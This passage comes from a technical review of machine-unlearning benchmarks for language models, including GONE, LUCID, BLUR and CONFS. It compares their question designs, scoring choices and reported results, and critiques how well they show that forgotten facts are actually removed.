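The checks stop a retained fact from giving away the forgotten one, but they can also make a failure to forget look like success. The chained questions depend on facts about citizenship, capitals and official languages, so Dahal and colleagues exclude those relations from the retained facts. Suppose a model has to forget who directed a film and then fails to name the director's country. GONE counts this as successful forgetting, even if the model still knows who directed the film and has lost the director's citizenship instead. A separate question about the director's citizenship would catch the mistake.

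### Results on GONE

Dahal and colleagues unlearned the facts from Llama 3 8B using only direct questions. The forgetting score is 1 minus ROUGE-L recall, so 1 means no word of the answer appeared in the reply. For retained facts, the score is the recall itself. UL-DPO trains the model to prefer other answers, while AlphaEdit and WISE are model-editing methods.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse | Multi-hop | Retained facts | Refusals |
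|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 | 0% |
| Gradient descent | 0.134 | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.908 | 0% |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0% |
| UL-DPO | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.366 | 0.380 | 0.783 | 11% |
| In-context refusal | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 72% |
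| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.289 | 0.348 | 0.514 | 23% |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.445 | 0.229 | 0.591 | 10% |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0% |

Inverse questions had the lowest forgetting score for five of the eight methods: NPO, UL-DPO, in-context refusal, AlphaEdit and NEDS. The gap was largest for NPO, whose score rose by 0.561 on direct questions but only by 0.113 on inverse ones. WISE, by contrast, had its highest score on inverse questions. For gradient ascent, multi-hop questions were the hardest to forget. Gradient descent barely changed the forgetting scores.

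Forgetting scores can be misleading on their own, because a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 1 in all four forgetting columns. In-context refusal has a similar problem. Instructing the model to refuse gives a forgetting score of 1.000 on direct questions, but the model also refuses many questions about retained facts, so its score on those falls from 0.728 to 0.273.

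Dahal and colleagues chose each method's learning rate using the harmonic mean of forgetting and retention, which is low if either is low. The scores in the table give harmonic means of 0.43 for in-context refusal, 0.76 for NPO and 0.82 for NEDS. But these values depend on which questions are used to measure forgetting. With inverse questions instead of direct ones, NPO's harmonic mean falls to 0.34.

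### NEDS and the connectivity score

NEDS is Dahal and colleagues' own method. It uses the graph during unlearning as well as for testing:

L(NEDS) = L(NPO) + λ · Σ wₙ · [ −log p(yₙ | xₙ) ].

The sum covers ten facts close to the target, where xₙ and yₙ are each fact's question and answer and wₙ is its weight. NEDS is therefore NPO with a retain loss on these nearby facts.

The near-perfect scores do not show that the facts are gone. Dahal and colleagues found that the average probability of the forgotten answers fell only from 0.943 to 0.786 on direct questions and from 0.920 to 0.760 on inverse ones. The model may have become unlikely to start an answer but still be able to finish it once started. That would mean the knowledge is suppressed, although Dahal and colleagues conclude that it is "removed, not hidden".

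Another of their experiments replaced up to 80% of the nearby facts with random ones to test whether NEDS depends on choosing nearby facts well. The scores for direct forgetting and retained facts barely moved, while the multi-hop forgetting score rose from 0.223 to 0.355. But even with the correct nearby facts, the direct forgetting score was only 0.062, compared with 1.000 in the main results. NEDS had hardly made the model forget anything in this experiment, so we can't conclude much about its robustness.

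NEDS also did worse at protecting neighbouring facts on RWKU, where those facts are more closely tied to the person being forgotten. NEDS lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 57.7, while NPO lowered it to 86.7. The clear separation between GONE's forgotten and retained facts probably helps NEDS.

To summarise leakage through a fact's relations, Dahal and colleagues propose a knowledge connectivity score (KCS), the average ROUGE-L recall over paraphrased, inverse and multi-hop questions. They report the change,

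ΔKCS = KCS(after unlearning) − KCS(before unlearning),

so a more negative number means more forgetting. They give −0.18 for NPO and −0.52 for NEDS.

These numbers are hard to match to the other results. In the Llama table, NEDS reduced recall by 0.63 on inverse questions and by 0.89 on the other two kinds, so no weighted average of them can be 0.52. Weighting the scores for the second model, Mistral 7B, by the number of questions gives about −0.52 for NEDS but −0.54 for NPO, so NEDS would have no advantage.

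An average can also hide a failure to forget on one type of question. Only 110 of the 732 questions in the score are inverse, so a model that answered all of those correctly and none of the others would have a KCS of 0.15, which looks like nearly complete forgetting.

### Questions drawn from the text itself

GONE asks several kinds of question about each fact. LUCID, by Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, instead tries to cover every fact in a body of text. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference and applies the method to MUSE in three steps:

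1. A language model trained for the task extracts triples from both the forget set and the retain set.
2. The program deletes any triple from the forget graph that also appears in the retain graph.
3. DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining triple with its original passage and writes about four questions.

The second step removed about a third of the facts, leaving 16,912 for the news articles and 27,254 for the Harry Potter books. LUCID produced 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books.

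MUSE has only 100 questions about its news articles and 100 about its books. Jiang and colleagues estimate that these cover 0.78% of the facts in the articles and 7.11% of those in the books. They count a fact as covered if a question mentions both of its entities, so the true figures are probably lower. By this rough measure, the book questions cover 2,922 facts, but all except 473 also appear in text the model is supposed to keep.

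The table shows how many news questions Llama 2 7B answered with every expected word.

| Model | MUSE, 100 questions | LUCID, 69,609 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 (6.7%) |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty on other changes | 18 | 3,702 (5.3%) |
| NPO with the same penalty | 19 | 3,780 (5.4%) |
| NPO with retain loss | 27 | 4,454 (6.4%) |
| Task vectors | 33 | 4,853 (7.0%) |

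Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID finds over a hundred times as many remembered answers as MUSE, but this is mostly because LUCID has about 700 times as many questions. The share of answers each unlearning method removed is a more useful comparison. Gradient ascent with a penalty removed 45% of the fully correct answers on MUSE's questions but only 21% on LUCID's, so the smaller test may have made forgetting look more complete than it was.

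With the shared facts included, the task-vector model fully answered 18,166 of 126,224 news questions. Without them, it fully answered 4,853. Part of this drop comes from the smaller question set, but the model also answered 24% of the removed questions and only 7% of the ones that stayed. In these results, including shared facts makes unlearning look less effective than it is, because the model is penalized for remembering facts it was supposed to keep. Jiang and colleagues describe the opposite effect.

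LUCID also counts two triples as the same fact only if they are identical, so it can miss a fact that the retained text states in reverse or implies through other facts. Each question tests one triple, so LUCID covers many facts but doesn't test whether reversed or multi-hop questions can reach them.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained facts

Some questions do not clearly belong on either side. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons and is asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient is also a potential weapon.

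Their benchmark, BLUR, tests a simpler kind of overlap by joining a question about forgotten material to one about retained material. For example, it asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from another series. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retained question that also appears in the unlearned model's reply. After NPO, joining the questions lowered this score from 0.30 to 0.15 for Harry Potter, from 0.19 to 0.06 for WMDP and from 0.19 to 0.05 for RWKU.

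Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearned models perform poorly when a query mixes the two kinds of information. But they do not report how the original model scores on the joined questions. The original model also has to answer two questions in one reply, which could lower its score even without unlearning.

Another BLUR test avoids this problem by replacing a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget set, so the correct answer stays the same. On WMDP, accuracy changed by less than two points after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, but after RMU it fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. This agrees with SUITE, where RMU seemed to react to the word "Challenger".

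In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP example before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. An RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, and a variant of RMU fell from 57.5% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy with their own method fell only from 56.6% to 43.0%, so the combined prompt could still be answered. An ordinary MMLU test would not show these drops.

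Both studies support including retained facts close to the forgotten ones. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that damage shrinks with distance from the forget set but does not disappear. GONE's retained facts share a subject with the forgotten fact, but its checks deliberately exclude facts that are close in other ways. A test needs nearby facts because they are better at revealing damage, and distant facts because they make it easier to tell a leak from legitimate knowledge, with a separate score for each group.

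### When the forget set does not match the model

A person who asks for their data to be deleted can't see what a model has learned about them. Their request may leave out facts the model knows and include others it never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied both problems. (This is not the team behind CURE.)

The researchers ran two experiments on 20 of TOFU's invented authors, dividing 15 questions about each author into three groups of five. The model learned the first two groups but never saw the third. In one experiment, the researchers unlearned only the first group. In the other, they also applied unlearning to the third. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, followed by the ROUGE-L score, after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

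| Forget set | Requested facts the model knew | Known facts left out of the request | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.996 / 0.986 | 0.995 / 0.991 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 / 0.424 | 0.624 / 0.631 | 0.658 / 0.640 |
| Known and never-known facts | 0.292 / 0.402 | 0.382 / 0.609 | 0.412 / 0.609 |

When an unlearning request left out some facts the model knew about an author, the model forgot those facts only about as much as it forgot facts about other authors. Unlearning five facts about a person therefore did little to remove five others, and a test limited to the requested facts would miss the ones that remained.

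Adding facts the model never knew lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors much further, from 0.658 to 0.412. Kim and colleagues explain this by approximating the effect of one training step:

change in loss on other facts ≈ η · (g_F · g_D),

where η is the step size, g_F is the gradient on the forget set and g_D is the gradient on the other facts. The product was much larger for never-known facts than for known ones. This makes sense, because an answer with a probability near 1 has a very small gradient at first, while an unlikely answer has a large one. Gradient ascent therefore makes its biggest changes for facts that were never there.

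The effect on the model's replies was much smaller. The ROUGE-L score for other authors was 0.609 with the never-known facts and 0.640 without them. The evidence for serious damage comes mainly from the probabilities.

The proposed fix, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own knowledge. The model describes the person, GPT-4o turns the description into triples and questions, and the model fills in further details, such as a book's publication year. CONFS then samples several answers to each question and drops the questions that the model answers inconsistently. With gradient ascent on TOFU, CONFS gave ROUGE-L scores of 0.374 on the forget set and 0.847 on the retain set, compared with 0.592 and 0.380 for a forget set built in the style of RWKU.

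Even so, Kim and colleagues classify 54% of the material in the CONFS forget set as never learned, compared with 68% for the RWKU-style set. A model can invent a detail about a person and repeat it consistently. Kim and colleagues argue that these false statements should still be removed because users will see them. That is reasonable for a deletion request, but questions about invented details can't be used to test whether the model has lost a true fact.

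### Choosing which questions to keep

The table compares four benchmarks on some of their main design choices.

| Benchmark | Source of facts | Only questions answered before unlearning? | Material used for unlearning | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GONE | Wikidata and ConceptNet | Yes | Direct questions | Average word overlap |
| FaithUn | Wikidata | No | Direct questions | Average accuracy |
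| LUCID | The forget and retain texts | No | Passages of text | Number of remembered answers |
| SUITE | Facts proposed by a model and checked by people | No | Direct and reversed questions | Share of facts that any query reveals |

Testing only facts the model knew before unlearning keeps ignorance from counting as forgetting. LUCID doesn't filter its questions this way, and the original model fully answered only 6.7% of LUCID's news questions.

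However, the filter keeps lucky guesses. It also has to be repeated for every model, and each ends up with a different set of questions, which makes models harder to compare. On GONE's multi-hop questions, Mistral's recall before unlearning was only 0.418, so Dahal and colleagues probably filtered the questions with Llama. NEDS's score of 0.999 on these questions therefore reflects a fall in recall of about 0.42, not the loss of every fact they cover. Qian and colleagues instead keep every question and divide by the original accuracy, which adjusts the overall score but doesn't show which facts the model lost.

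**Relations with many answers** also make it hard to write realistic questions that can be scored cleanly. Dahal and colleagues report inverse and multi-hop scores only for Wikidata, because they consider its relations mostly unambiguous. But of the seven relations they list, only capitals normally have a single answer in both directions. For the others, the question writer has to add details to narrow the question to one answer, and those details may give the answer away.

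Leaving these relations out would make scoring easier but would also remove common questions, such as what a certain author has written. A yes-or-no question about one triple, like those of Wei and colleagues, avoids the ambiguity, but it tests whether the model recognises the fact, not whether it will name it.

### Training and scoring

GONE uses only direct questions for unlearning and saves every other form for the test, which shows whether forgetting spreads to forms that weren't used in unlearning. SUITE's training data includes reversed questions, so its reverse score can't show this. But a developer who wants to remove a fact would use every available form of question, and SUITE's approach is closer to that.

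Developers could train on every question form they can think of, then have someone else test the model with an additional form they did not use. SUITE does part of this with its indirect questions. Peleg and colleagues found that, after sequential unlearning, adversarial prompts not used in training by any of the methods increased the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points. They acknowledge that SUITE may still have blind spots.

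An average score describes how the model does on a typical question, while a worst-case score counts a fact as remembered if any question reveals it. The worst-case score is closer to the risk in a privacy request, because a user needs only one question to expose the fact. But each extra question gives the model another chance to guess correctly, so worst-case scores can't be compared between benchmarks with different numbers of questions.

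For retained facts, the average is more sensible. Nobody can list everything a model should still know, and a worst-case rule would fail almost any model for losing a single detail.

All these scores need a chance level for comparison. Hu and colleagues take random guessing as the target for multiple-choice questions, while GONE treats a forgetting score of 1 as perfect even for free-text answers. All 16 of GONE's chain patterns end in a place or a language, which a model that had lost the fact would sometimes guess correctly. NEDS's multi-hop score of 1.000 on Llama therefore suggests that the model has learned to avoid the answers. GONE has no reference model to show what score to expect, but testers could estimate it by asking the same kinds of question about obscure entities the model has never encountered, with the same range of countries and languages as answers.

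### Questions written by language models

All these benchmarks use language models to write questions. LUCID's 181,000 questions are too many for people to write, and a model can follow rules such as leaving out the answer or the bridge entity. But an error at one stage carries over into the next.

Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of 100 passages from each collection. Of the extracted triples, 76% were accurate for the news and 61% for the books. The questions were clear 99% of the time, and the answers matched the text for 91% of the news questions and 84% of the book questions. If the sample is typical, about 18,000 of the questions about the Harry Potter books have a wrong answer in the answer key. A model that answers one of those correctly would be counted as having forgotten the fact.

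Qian and colleagues use a second language model to break each multi-hop question into its parts and reject any question whose parts don't match the original facts. This catches badly formed questions, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote them. Peleg and colleagues had people review the 25 facts on each topic, which is practical only for a small set. For a large set, testers can check a random sample by hand and publish the error rate for each kind of question separately, since inverse and multi-hop questions leave more room for mistakes than direct ones.
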